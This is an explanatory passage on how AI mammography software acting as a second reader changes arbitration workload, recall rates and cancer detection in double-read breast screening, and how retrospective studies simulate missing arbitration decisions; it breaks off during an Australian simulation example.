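# How AI input changes arbitration and consensus decisions in breast screening

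## How two readers and an arbitration step decide who is recalled

Breast cancer screening means regularly X-raying women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small. A standard examination produces four X-ray images, called mammograms, with two views of each breast. Scotland invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years, and Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Specialists later study the images and decide whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for further tests. Most recalls are false alarms. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) followed 1.1 million English women and found that roughly one in five of those recalled had cancer. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV) of recall.

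In the United States, a single radiologist usually decides whether to recall a woman. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two people read every mammogram and a third reader or a small group settles any disagreement. Arbitration is any procedure that turns the readers' opinions into one final decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now also read mammograms, so it can supply one of the opinions, inform the arbitrators, or arbitrate itself. The baseline for judging it is how people resolved their disagreements before AI was introduced.

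### From the mammogram to the letter

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) guidance *Breast screening*, updated in September 2024, makes double reading mandatory. The readers are radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 cases a year. The first reader looks at the new images, normally next to the woman's prior images (her mammograms from earlier rounds), and enters an opinion in the national screening system. A reader who thinks a mammogram is suspicious enough to consider recall flags it and must give a reason. The second reader then reads the same images.

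If neither reader flags the case, the woman gets a normal result and waits for her next routine invitation. If both flag it, she is usually recalled. If only one does, the case is discordant and goes to arbitration. The screening office then sorts the cases by outcome. In the NHS process map *Right results pathway*, women who are recalled get a clinic appointment and a letter, and women with a normal result get only a letter. Each woman should have her result within two weeks of her screening visit, which leaves little time for an arbitration meeting.

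Readers agree on the great majority of cases, mainly because most mammograms are plainly normal. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, tabulated the decisions on 401,682 English women screened between 2012 and 2014, whose two readers could not see each other's opinions. Both readers flagged 3.2% of the women for recall, exactly one flagged 3.6%, and neither flagged 93.3%. Counting cancers diagnosed at that screen, before the next one or at the next one, about 26% of the women with two flags had cancer, compared with 5% of those with one flag and 0.8% of those with none. An arbiter therefore sees about one cancer in every 21 cases on which the readers disagree. Readers disagree less often when they have prior images. They disagreed on 6.4% of women at their first screen and 2.8% of those who had been screened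 before.

Seeing the first reader's opinion can also influence the second reader. The English software can hide that opinion, but centres choose whether to use this feature, and in the data that Cooper and colleagues analysed, the second reader was blinded for only 34% of women. When the first reader had flagged a woman at her first screen, the second reader also flagged her 69.8% of the time if blinded and 74.7% of the time if not. When the first reader had passed the case, blinding made no difference (2.3% were flagged either way). Seeing a flag therefore leads some second readers to flag the case too, so a case that would have gone to arbitration can go straight to recall.

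The final recall rate was slightly lower when the second reader was blinded, 3.96% against 4.16%, with no clear difference in cancers found. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between centres rather than blinding, because first readers, who see nobody else's opinion, also flagged fewer women when the second reader was blinded.

### A third reader or a meeting

The English women came from a trial at 46 centres. At 13 of them a single third reader arbitrated, and the other 33 used a consensus meeting, in which two or more readers look at the case together. Nobody seems to have established which works better. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, reviewed 26 studies and found none that compared the accuracy of a third reader with that of a group on discordant cases. Some British units favoured meetings because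 they expected a group to miss fewer cancers, or because colleagues learn from the discussion. The reviewers found no evidence that groups miss fewer cancers.

They did find reasons to be wary of discussion, since one member can dominate and people may shift their judgement towards what they think the others want to hear. One research team took the majority view on discordant cases without letting its readers discuss them, so that nobody could overrule a colleague by force of personality.

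The decision rule inside a meeting also affects who is recalled. In one Dutch study that Hackney and colleagues describe, the two readers first discussed their disagreements and resolved 45% of them. A panel decided the rest and recalled a woman if even one member thought it necessary. Such a panel will recall more women than one that needs a majority, even if the members of both read the images the same way. In Norway from 1996 to 2005, if a radiologist had rated a case as at least "indeterminate", the meeting could not dismiss it without that radiologist's agreement.

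Programmes also differ in which cases they arbitrate. Many English centres arbitrate only the cases where the two readers disagree. NHS guidance allows a centre to arbitrate cases that both readers flagged as well, and strongly advises it where recall rates are above the national standard. In Norway, cases that both readers flagged normally go to arbitration too. Each radiologist there scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 ("probably benign") from either radiologist is enough to send the case to a consensus meeting. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* describes a similar rule in Germany, in its account of the screening unit in Münster. Both readers there meet with a third physician, who runs the follow-up assessments, to discuss every suspicious finding, whether one or both of them noticed it.

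Under rules like these, a woman may not be recalled even if both radiologists flag her mammogram. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) analysed 487,118 Norwegian women in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. Their counts imply that consensus meetings dismissed about 23% of the cases that both radiologists had flagged.

### What arbitration did before AI

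An arbitrator normally sees only cases that at least one reader has flagged, so, as the NHS guidance points out, arbitration cannot raise the sensitivity of the reading (the share of cancers it catches). The second reader can add women to the recall list, but the arbitrator can only remove them, which cuts unnecessary recalls.

The largest English figures show both effects. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covered 805,206 women at 33 centres. The first reader flagged 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers flagged 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%, a smaller share than the first reader alone had flagged. Arbitration spared about 17,000 women a recall, a third of those flagged. Only the second reader flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers found (8.9%).

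The first reader's 4.76% recall rate is not quite what a lone reader's would be, because someone who knows that a colleague and an arbiter will follow can flag more freely. The extra cancers were on average smaller and of lower grade, and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts). Finding these early may help the woman, or it may mean treating something that would never have harmed her. Cooper and colleagues note that the value of double reading is still disputed because of this uncertainty.

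Without arbitration, the second reader's flags add to the recalls. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 Dutch mammograms, the second reader raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% and cancer detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens.

It is hard to measure how many such cancers an arbiter would dismiss in a programme that arbitrates, because a woman who is sent home has no biopsy. Another Dutch study, summarised by Hackney and colleagues, avoided this problem because the programme had recalled every discordant case among 84,927 mammograms. The researchers knew which of these women had cancer, and they asked a third radiologist to arbitrate afterwards. For the blinded readings, arbitration would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% and raised the PPV from 22% to 31%, but sensitivity would have fallen from 83% to 76%. That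 is a substantial drop, though the third radiologist's decisions had no consequences for patients, and people may arbitrate differently when their decisions do.

When arbitration actually decides who is recalled, the cancers it misses are diagnosed later, either as interval cancers, found after a negative screen and before the next one is due, or as next-round cancers, found at the next scheduled screen. Of the 27,008 Norwegian women whom a meeting sent home after a discordant reading, 340 (1.3%) were diagnosed with an interval or next-round cancer within two years. Among all the women whom meetings dismissed, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times those of women whom neither radiologist had flagged, and the odds of a next-round cancer were 2.8 times as high. Not all of these cancers were mistakes by the meeting, since Martiniussen and colleagues counted by woman and the later cancer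 could be somewhere other than the original finding. Still, a flag from one radiologist is associated with a higher risk of later cancer even after a meeting has dismissed it.

Nuala Healy of Cambridge University Hospitals and colleagues reviewed five years of meetings, 2010 to 2014, held to settle disagreements between readers at a single unit in Dublin. Three to five radiologists, sometimes including one of the original readers, met biweekly. They discussed 2,565 women and referred 40% for assessment, Radiology Business reported. Of those referred, 108 had cancer, about one in ten. Of the women who later returned for a routine screen, 12 had cancer at the site that had caused the original disagreement. There were also eight recorded interval cancers, which may be an undercount because the unit's records of them were poor. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography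 make sense?*, the discordant cases made up 1.3% of the unit's 187,333 screens, but referrals from the meetings accounted for 9.4% of all the cancers it diagnosed.

The consensus recall proportion is the share of arbitrated cases that end in recall. The table gives it for discordant cases only, so that programmes that also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged can be compared with programmes that don't. The English and Norwegian proportions come from the counts in Quinn and colleagues and in Martiniussen and colleagues.

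| Programme | Screens | Discordant | Discordant cases recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 22 centres | 401,682 | 3.6% | about 23% |
| Norway | 487,118 | 7.4% | 25% |
| Dublin, one unit | 187,333 | 1.3% | 40% |

The English 23% is calculated as if every agreed flag led to a recall, but some centres arbitrated those as well, so the true figure may be higher. For Norway, adding the agreed flags means that about 10% of screens in this sample went to consensus, compared with the programme's average of 7% over its first 20 years. A Barcelona programme described in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* falls in between, with 5.6% of 28,636 women's mammograms going to consensus or arbitration.

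The proportion in the last column depends as much on how readily the readers flag cases as on how the panel judges them, so it doesn't rank panels by strictness. Norwegian radiologists send "probably benign" findings to the meeting, so the meeting dismisses many of them. Dublin's readers seldom disagreed, and a larger share of their disagreements looked worth pursuing. Across the older studies in Hackney and colleagues' review, the proportion ranged from 27% to 50% for single arbiters and from 31% to 66% for consensus meetings.

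### Variation between pairs of readers

Differences of this kind also appear within a single service. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations in the north-east of Scotland. Eleven readers formed 81 pairs, with the same two people counted as a different pair if they read in the opposite order. A third reader, who could see both earlier opinions, settled disagreements. The share of arbitrated cases that ended in recall ranged from 0% to 100% across pairs.

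The extremes of that range belong to pairs that read few cases together. The pair with the fewest read 118. At the English rate of disagreement, it would have sent about four cases to the arbiter, and an arbiter who recalls one case in four would dismiss all four about a third of the time by chance. The range was narrower among pairs that read more cases together. So the range is poor evidence that arbiters favoured some pairs over others, because a handful of cases is too few to judge arbitration by.

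The more solid finding is that second readers in this service agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. The second readers started out blinded to the first opinion but could choose to look at it. De Vries and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two readers always agree. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair at 0.4. The study found no link between a pair's agreement and its recall or cancer detection rates, though it had no data on interval cancers.

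Quinn and colleagues found that agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates, apparently because each flagged different healthy women.

### What an AI system produces, and where it enters

An AI system for mammography analyses the images and produces a score that rises with the likelihood of cancer. Many systems also mark suspicious regions. People then decide what the score should trigger. In a Swedish study that the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes, no radiologist would read a mammogram that scored below one threshold, and a mammogram that scored above another would get extra assessment even after two radiologists had passed it.

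When the software acts as a reader, it flags examinations that score above a threshold called its operating point. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used an operating point set in advance on an ordinary screening population and applied it to 758 examinations. The AI flagged 261 of the 379 women with cancer and 15 of the 379 without. A lower operating point would have caught at least as many cancers and flagged at least as many women without cancer. Human readers also have something like an operating point, as their differing recall rates show, but nobody can set it to a chosen value.

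Such a system can enter arbitration in three places. One is as an AI reader, whose opinion must be reconciled with those of the other readers. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, cancer detection was no worse when the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI. Arbitrators then have to review AI-only flags, which are cases that the software flagged and no human reader did, and they often have more cases to review overall.

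The AI can also inform the people who decide without having a vote, by showing them a score or a marked region on the screen during the meeting. The Münster researchers studied this use. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists at 12 German sites could instead choose to use AI support during the initial reading. Support at that stage can change a reader's opinion before there is any disagreement to settle, as can seeing the first reader's opinion. A programme can combine these uses, for instance by counting the AI as a reader and then showing its marks to the panel.

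Finally, the AI can settle the disagreement in place of the third reader. In 2009 James and Cornford tested this idea with computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on the image. They ran it on 240 cases that had gone to arbitration in a British programme, and it marked too many harmless spots to do the arbiter's job.

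## How an AI reader changes the number and mix of cases sent to arbitration

When AI takes the second reader's place, every mammogram gets one human opinion and one AI opinion. Both may flag the woman, or only the human, or only the AI. The recall rate is the sum of what these three groups contribute:

recall rate = (share of women flagged by both × proportion of them recalled) + (share flagged only by the human × proportion of them recalled) + (share flagged only by the AI × proportion of them recalled)

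The shares depend on how the two readers judge the images, while the proportions depend on the arbitrators and the local rule. The first proportion is 100% at centres that arbitrate only discordant cases, and lower at centres that arbitrate every flagged case. The formula also applies to two human readers if the second reader takes the AI's place.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, compared the two arrangements for 45,602 women at two London centres. They paired the first reader's original opinion once with the second reader's and once with that of a Google AI system, and 22 NHS readers then arbitrated the resulting cases in pairs. Centre 1 arbitrates only discordant cases. Its published figures imply this breakdown, with the two kinds of discordant case added together:

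| Centre 1 | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Flagged by one only | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Discordant cases recalled | about 27% | about 23% |
| Recall rate | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Arbitrations more than doubled, but the recall rate fell. The AI agreed with the first reader's flags only about half as often as the second human reader had, so 1.7 fewer women per 100 were recalled without arbitration. Arbitration recalled 1.1 more per 100, which only partly offset this drop.

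### Why there are so many AI-only flags

An AI reader usually flags more of the women whom the first reader passed than a second human reader does. One reason is that human readers compare new images with prior ones, which the Google system does not analyse. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested this system on 115,973 women at five English screening services. At a woman's first screen, when there are no prior images, the AI flagged 7.1% of women and the first reader 11.8%. At later screens the AI flagged more women than the first reader, about 6.4% compared with about 4.5%, as calculated from the overall figures.

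In the GEMINI evaluation in Aberdeen, senior readers reviewed 1,345 mammograms that the AI had flagged but routine double reading had not recalled (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). They dismissed 1,290 of them, 54% of these because the prior images showed no notable change.

Human second readers may also agree with the first reader more often than an AI reader does, because they can see the first reader's opinion and the AI works without it. Second readers could see that opinion at four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, including both London services.

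An AI reader may also flag different women than a radiologist would. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, reported the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. The AI flagged 5.7% of the women, and at least one of the two radiologists flagged 7.4%. But when the AI was paired with one radiologist, at least one of the pair flagged 8.9%, so the women the AI flagged overlapped less with that radiologist's than the other radiologist's did.

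Cancer can be rare among the extra cases. The 1,345 mammograms in Aberdeen led to 11 cancer diagnoses, or one in 122. Before AI, about one in 21 discordant cases in England involved cancer, though that count included cancers found years later. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a similar exercise with nearly 10,000 mammograms at the Derby and Burton hospitals. The AI flagged 1,135 that the radiologists had not. One of those women was recalled, and she did not have cancer. The radiologists flagged 139 that the AI had passed, and eight of those women had cancer.

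Both places used the AI in addition to two human readers. If the AI replaced one of them, it would flag some women whom that reader would also have flagged, and those flags would probably include more cancers.

### The effect of the local arbitration rule

With AI as the second reader, the share of women whose cases went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at centre 1 and from 11.3% to 13.8% at centre 2. The AI's accuracy was very similar at both centres. Much of the difference between the centres comes from their arbitration rules, because centre 2 arbitrates every flagged case, including those on which the readers agree.

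At centre 1 the AI creates extra arbitrations when it flags women whom the first reader passed, and when it passes women whom the first reader flagged and who would otherwise have gone straight to recall. At centre 2 women flagged by the first reader go to arbitration regardless of the AI's result, so only the AI's additional flags create extra arbitrations. If centre 1 had arbitrated every flag, its arbitration rate would have risen by 3.8 percentage points, from about 7.1% to 10.9%, instead of by 5.5.

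The increase would still be larger than centre 2's 2.5 points. At centre 2, at least one of the two human readers flagged 11.2% of the women without cancer, compared with 6.4% at centre 1. The arbitration rule may encourage readers to flag more women, and AI adds fewer cases when it replaces a reader who flags many. But flagging habits vary even under the same rule. In the larger English study, two of the five services arbitrated every flag, and with human readers alone they sent 12.1% and 5.6% of cases to arbitration.

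ScreenTrustCAD also sent every flag to a consensus meeting. Replacing one radiologist with AI would have raised the number of discussions by 21%, from 7,384 to 8,946 per 100,000 women, which is close to the 22% increase at centre 2. The recall rate nevertheless fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.8%, because the panels recalled 31% of the women they discussed, down from 40%. They recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

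*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger increase. The study combined the first reader's opinion with an AI system's for 275,900 past screens in Britain and Hungary, and the share of cases in which the two readers disagreed rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. At the British sites, the AI flagged 10% to 11% of women without cancer, compared with 3% to 5% for the first readers. Nobody arbitrated these cases again, but counting disagreements requires only the two readers' opinions, so the arbitration rate is more dependable than any recall rate simulated from it.

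### Choosing the operating point

Raising the AI's operating point reduces the number of cases it flags, and so the number sent to arbitration. In Aberdeen, a higher one would have cut the additional reviews from 1,345 to 896 while still flagging 10 of the 11 extra cancers. That is a good trade-off, but it is based on very few cancers.

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed larger simulations that tried two settings each. In an Australian study, arbitrations rose by 305% at one operating point and 113% at a stricter one. In a Danish study the increases were 78% and 38%. The stricter Danish setting also lowered the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.7%, the same as with two human readers, but cancer detection fell from 5.5 to 5.1 per 1,000 women. Two human readers had found 5.7. (The review's table lists ScreenTrustCAD as a 21% fall in arbitrations,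 but the trial reported a 21% rise.)

A programme therefore has to decide what the threshold should achieve. The ScreenTrustCAD team chose one that let the AI and one radiologist find 2% more cancers than two radiologists on older images. In the trial, the AI and one radiologist found 4% more. Kelly and colleagues limited the workload directly when they ran their system in the background at two London services in 2023 and 2024. They aimed to keep the proportion of women flagged by the AI at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the rate with human readers.

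Their initial thresholds, set on images from 2016, missed the first target badly. After about two weeks, the AI had flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers had flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team raised the operating points, the AI flagged 6.7% and 10%, and the first readers flagged 4.7% at both services. One service now met the target, but the other was still far above it.

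New equipment was probably part of the problem. In the retrospective data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. Changes in readers' habits and in the mix of women screened may also have contributed. If a centre replaces its X-ray machines without checking the AI's threshold, more cases could go to arbitration even though the software is the same.

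### When extra arbitrations cancel the saving

Replacing one of two readers with AI saves one read per woman. If it also adds *d* arbitrations per woman, and each arbitration takes as much working time as *k* single reads, the net saving is 1 − *kd* reads per woman. The break-even point is *k* = 1/*d*. At centre 1, the arbitration rate rose by 0.055, so there is no net saving if an arbitration takes as long as about 18 reads or more. The break-even point is about 40 reads at centre 2 and 64 in ScreenTrustCAD.

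The table also shows the percentage of reading time saved for two possible lengths of time per arbitration. The totals for both arrangements include arbitration time. The row for the five English services also includes women whose images the AI could not process and who still needed two human readers.

| Setting | Arbitrated, two humans | Arbitrated, human and AI | Break-even, in reads | Saving at 5 reads | Saving at 12.5 reads |
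|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, centre 1 | 3.9% | 9.4% | 18 | 33% | 13% |
| London, centre 2 | 11.3% | 13.8% | 40 | 34% | 20% |
| Five English services | 6.2% | 9.9% | 25 | 32% | 17% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 7.4% | 8.9% | 64 | 39% | 28% |
| Britain and Hungary | 3.3% | 12.3% | 11 | 25% | 5% more work |

For the two London centres, Warren and colleagues published savings of 36% at centre 1, 44% at centre 2 and 40% overall, counting each arbitration as five reads. These are higher than the 33%, 34% and 34% calculated from their own counts. The difference seems to come from the denominator, because dividing the net saving by the screen reads alone, without the time spent on the human readers' own arbitrations, gives exactly the published percentages.

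At centre 1, for example, AI saved 23,019 reads but added 1,267 arbitrations. Counting each arbitration as five reads, the net saving is 16,684 reads, or 36% of the 46,038 original screen reads. Including the 891 original arbitrations raises the original total to 50,493 reads and lowers the saving to 33%. Counting the original arbitrations makes a bigger difference at centre 2, where the panel already had 2,558 cases to settle. Kelly and colleagues included arbitration in the total, and their published saving is 32%. The London percentages also leave out the 8.7% of women whose images the AI could not process. Including them lowers the overall saving to about 31%.

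### What an arbitration costs

The estimate that one arbitration takes as long as five reads comes from a 2005 British study, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single read took 25. The estimate may be too low for consensus meetings, because two or more people spend that time together. Consensus meetings were the usual method at the English centres that Cooper and colleagues studied.

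Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that Norwegian consensus discussions averaged 2 minutes 12 seconds and involved two or sometimes three radiologists, while a single read averaged 41 seconds. A discussion therefore took roughly as much working time as six to ten reads. To allow for work outside the recorded intervals, they assumed five minutes for 2.5 radiologists and one minute per read, which gives the 12.5 reads in the table. At 12.5 reads per discussion, the AI would still save time in four of the five settings, though much less, and would add work in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues estimated a saving of 30% to 45%, but they assumed that an arbitration takes at most four times as long as a read.

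The extra cases that AI sends to arbitration may be quicker to settle than the usual ones. In Aberdeen, a team member timed the additional reviews with a stopwatch. Of these, 63% took no more than 30 seconds and about 90% no more than a minute, whereas an ordinary arbitration there takes one to two minutes. Those panels knew that routine reading had already decided against recall, which must have made the cases easier to dismiss. When AI is one of only two readers, only one person has looked at the images before the panel does, so the arbitrators may want to take longer.

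The number of arbitrators also affects how many human reads AI saves. The main workflow of de Vries and colleagues would drop the second human read when the AI and the first reader both passed a case, and would send the AI's remaining flags for additional review. This would save 31% of human reads if one person did each additional review, 25% with two people and 19% with three.

At some English services, radiographers read mammograms but do not arbitrate, so AI could reduce their work while giving radiologists more. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that replacing a reader with AI may simply move the work to arbitration. If one arbitration takes as much work as five reads, most of the saving remains in every setting in the table except the British and Hungarian simulation, where nearly half is lost. Even with an overall saving, a service could have too few arbitrators to handle the extra cases.

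Recalls can take more radiologist time than arbitrations. Hovda and colleagues estimate that assessing a recalled woman takes a radiologist an hour, the same time as 60 screen reads. Screen reading occupied the equivalent of 6.5 full-time radiologists in Norway in 2024, about 9% of the radiologist workforce at the breast centres, and AI could free about 3.3 of them. If the share of cases going to consensus rose from 7.2% to 10%, the extra meetings would occupy 1.2 full-time radiologists. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would occupy 4.6, more than AI would free.

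In ScreenTrustCAD, combining AI with one radiologist led to 131 fewer recalls per 100,000 women than using two radiologists. Based on the Norwegian times, avoiding those assessments would save as much work as about 7,900 reads. The 1,562 extra consensus discussions would take roughly the same amount of work, at five reads each.

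## How retrospective studies estimate arbitration decisions that nobody made

The burden of the extra arbitrations depends partly on how many of them end in recall. Most early estimates came from retrospective studies, in which researchers run the software on old mammograms and compare its results with what later happened to the women. These studies can cover hundreds of thousands of women without putting them at risk, but the records lack some of the arbitration decisions the researchers need. The AI's result often differs from the first reader's in cases where both human readers agreed, and centres that arbitrate only disagreements never arbitrated those cases.

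Marinovich, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, compared a commercial AI system with radiologists on 108,970 consecutive mammograms from Western Australia. On 20,120 of those screens (18%), the radiologist and the AI disagreed and the records held no arbitration decision. Researchers can leave such cases out, as Larsen and colleagues did in a Norwegian study of 122,969 examinations, but then the recall rate omits the cases that the AI adds. Otherwise they have to assume an outcome, and the results depend heavily on that assumption.

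### Reusing the second reader's opinion

When the first reader and the AI agreed, Sharma and colleagues took their shared opinion as the decision. When they disagreed, the researchers used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the second reader's opinion.

When no arbitration took place, the second reader had normally agreed with the first, so falling back on the second reader's opinion means upholding the first reader's decision over the AI's. The rule therefore dismisses every AI flag on a woman whom both readers had cleared.

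A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose 10,000 women attend a centre that arbitrates only disagreements:

| Human readers | AI | Women | What settles the simulated case | Recalled originally | Recalled in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | Flag | 180 | Agreement | 180 | 180 |
| Both flagged | Pass | 120 | Second reader's flag | 120 | 120 |
| Only first flagged | Flag | 60 | Agreement | 30 | 60 |
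| Only first flagged | Pass | 140 | Old arbitration | 20 | 20 |
| Only second flagged | Flag | 60 | Old arbitration | 30 | 30 |
| Only second flagged | Pass | 140 | Agreement | 20 | 0 |
| Neither flagged | Flag | 800 | Second reader's pass | 0 | 0 |
| Neither flagged | Pass | 8,500 | Agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | | 400 | 410 |

Arbitrations rise from 400 to 1,120, but the recall rate rises only from 4.0% to 4.1%. Most of the arbitrations concern the 800 women whom only the AI flagged, and the simulation recalls none of them. Suppose that 15 of these women have a cancer that doctors diagnose later, and that a real panel would recall 40 of the 800, including 4 of the 15. The recall rate would then be 4.5%, and the programme would find 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than the simulation estimates.

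The simulation also errs in the other direction by recalling all 120 women whom both humans flagged and the AI passed. A real panel would see one human flag and one AI pass, and would probably decide not to recall some of these women. This group may not be small, because the AI seldom flagged the same women as the first reader at London centre 1. So the rule understates recalls and cancers among the AI-only flags, but its estimate of the overall recall rate could be too high or too low.

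Under this rule, the AI's false alarms hardly worsen its measured results. If the software flagged all 10,000 women, the simulation would recall 550 of them and still find every cancer that the original readers found.

In Sharma and colleagues' simulation, the British recall rate was 3.8% both with AI and with two human readers, and cancer detection was 8.6 per 1,000 with AI compared with 8.8 with two human readers. In Hungary, the recall rate was 7.8% with AI compared with 9.2% with two human readers, and detection was 7.6 per 1,000 compared with 7.7. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the AI arrangement was no worse at finding cancer, allowing for a relative loss of up to 10%.

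This test is weak because software that never flagged anyone would still have kept 2,086 of the 2,310 cancers found at screening. The first reader had flagged those women, and the programme had gone on to recall them. The loss would have been 9.7%, just inside the margin before allowing for chance. The real software did much better, but the difference could be measured only on cancers that the first reader had not flagged.

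The simulation also counts few of the AI's detections of cancers that the human readers missed. The AI flagged 111 of the 373 known interval cancers, while the first reader had flagged 26. After simulated arbitration, the human and AI pair kept only 27 of the 111, along with 37 of the 177 next-round cancers that the AI had flagged. If arbitrators had also recalled the other women whose interval or next-round cancers the AI had flagged, and those cancers had been found, detection would have been about 0.8 per 1,000 higher.

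Sharma and colleagues therefore call their detection figures a lower bound. They are less cautious about recalls, suggesting that a sensitive AI may help reduce them, though they add that live studies should confirm this.

The same software later went into live use in Hungary as an additional reader. Arbitrators there reviewed cases that double reading had cleared but the AI had flagged. According to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, this review found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls, which raised the recall rate by 0.28 percentage points. A retrospective study using the second-reader rule would have counted none of these additional cancers or recalls.

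### A workflow that needs fewer assumptions

Studies can avoid this problem by simulating a workflow in which most of the decisions are already on record. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) did this for 306,839 British screens. The AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first. When they disagreed, the simulation used the original second reader's decision and, if necessary, the original arbitration decision. The recall rate fell from 4.4% to 4.1%, and detection was 8.0 per 1,000 compared with 8.1.

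These figures are a more believable forecast because the workflow does include a second person. They still assume that this person would decide the same way after the AI had removed most of the easy cases. The workflow also can't find a cancer that both humans passed as normal, even though the AI flagged 41% of the interval cancers.

Oberije and colleagues estimated that an additional review of cases that readers passed but the AI flagged would find another 1.2 cancers per 1,000. They based this on the only two places with both retrospective and live results. In Hungary, the AI had flagged 25% of interval cancers on old images, and live detection rose by 0.7 to 1.6 per 1,000. In Aberdeen, it had flagged 34%, and the 11 extra cancers that de Vries and colleagues reported amount to 1.0 per 1,000 women. The screening interval was two years in Hungary and three in Aberdeen, so it is hard to derive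 a rate for converting the percentage of interval cancers flagged into extra cancers found in live use.

### Simulating an arbitrator

Another approach is to simulate an arbitrator who can side with the AI. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, studied 257,671 screens from Southern Denmark, with AI in place of the first reader. They kept the original arbitration decisions where they existed and simulated the missing ones to be about as accurate as those of the real arbitrators.

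The AI was tested at two operating points, one where it caught the same share of cancers as the first reader and one where it correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer.

| | Two human readers | AI matched on cancers caught | AI matched on women correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration rate | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Recall rate | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 73.9% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
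| Cancers originally found at screening | 1,479 | 1,425 | 1,413 |
| Interval cancers flagged for recall | 30 | 130 | 109 |

(The review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière puts detection at the stricter Danish setting at 5.1 per 1,000. The study's own counts of screen-detected cancers give about 5.5 at both settings, so the 5.1 looks like an error.)

With AI, the simulated programme misses some of the cancers that the radiologists found but detects a larger number of interval cancers. Nearly all of these added detections must come from simulated decisions, since the original process had recalled few of these women. The result therefore depends on whether an arbitrator would recognise these cancers as well as the simulation assumes.

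There are good reasons to doubt that arbitrators would match their measured accuracy on cases that only the AI flagged. That accuracy comes from cases that at least one radiologist had flagged, and a cancer that two radiologists passed is probably harder to see. It may be too high even for the cases they did arbitrate, because a cancer they dismissed counts as a miss only if it is found before the next screen or within two years.

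The AI may also have flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong place on her mammogram. Elhakim and colleagues cite earlier research on an older version of the software, limited to interval cancers that had left at least minimal signs on the mammogram. The software marked the correct location in only 58% of the cancers it flagged. If an arbitrator correctly dismisses a harmless spot that the AI marked, the simulation may still count the woman's cancer as detected.

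The outcome also depends on which human the AI replaces. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) ran a different AI system on 249,402 screens from the same region and simulated missing arbitrations in the same way. When the AI replaced the first reader, detection was 6.09 cancers per 1,000 screens, compared with 6.03 for two human readers, with no clear change in the recall rate. When it replaced the second reader, detection was 5.91 and recalls fell by 2.2%. Detection was lower without the second readers because they were generally more experienced.

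A study that reports only one of these arrangements could therefore make the same software look better or worse. Both Danish studies also chose the AI's operating points using data from the same women on whom they then tested it, which may overstate its performance.

### Simulating an arbitrator whom the AI influences

Researchers in Victoria, Australia, simulated every arbitration, even where a real decision existed. In their records, third readers had recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer whose cases they read and 43.7% of those without cancer. The researchers set each woman's chance of recall at one of these rates, depending on whether she turned out to have cancer, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

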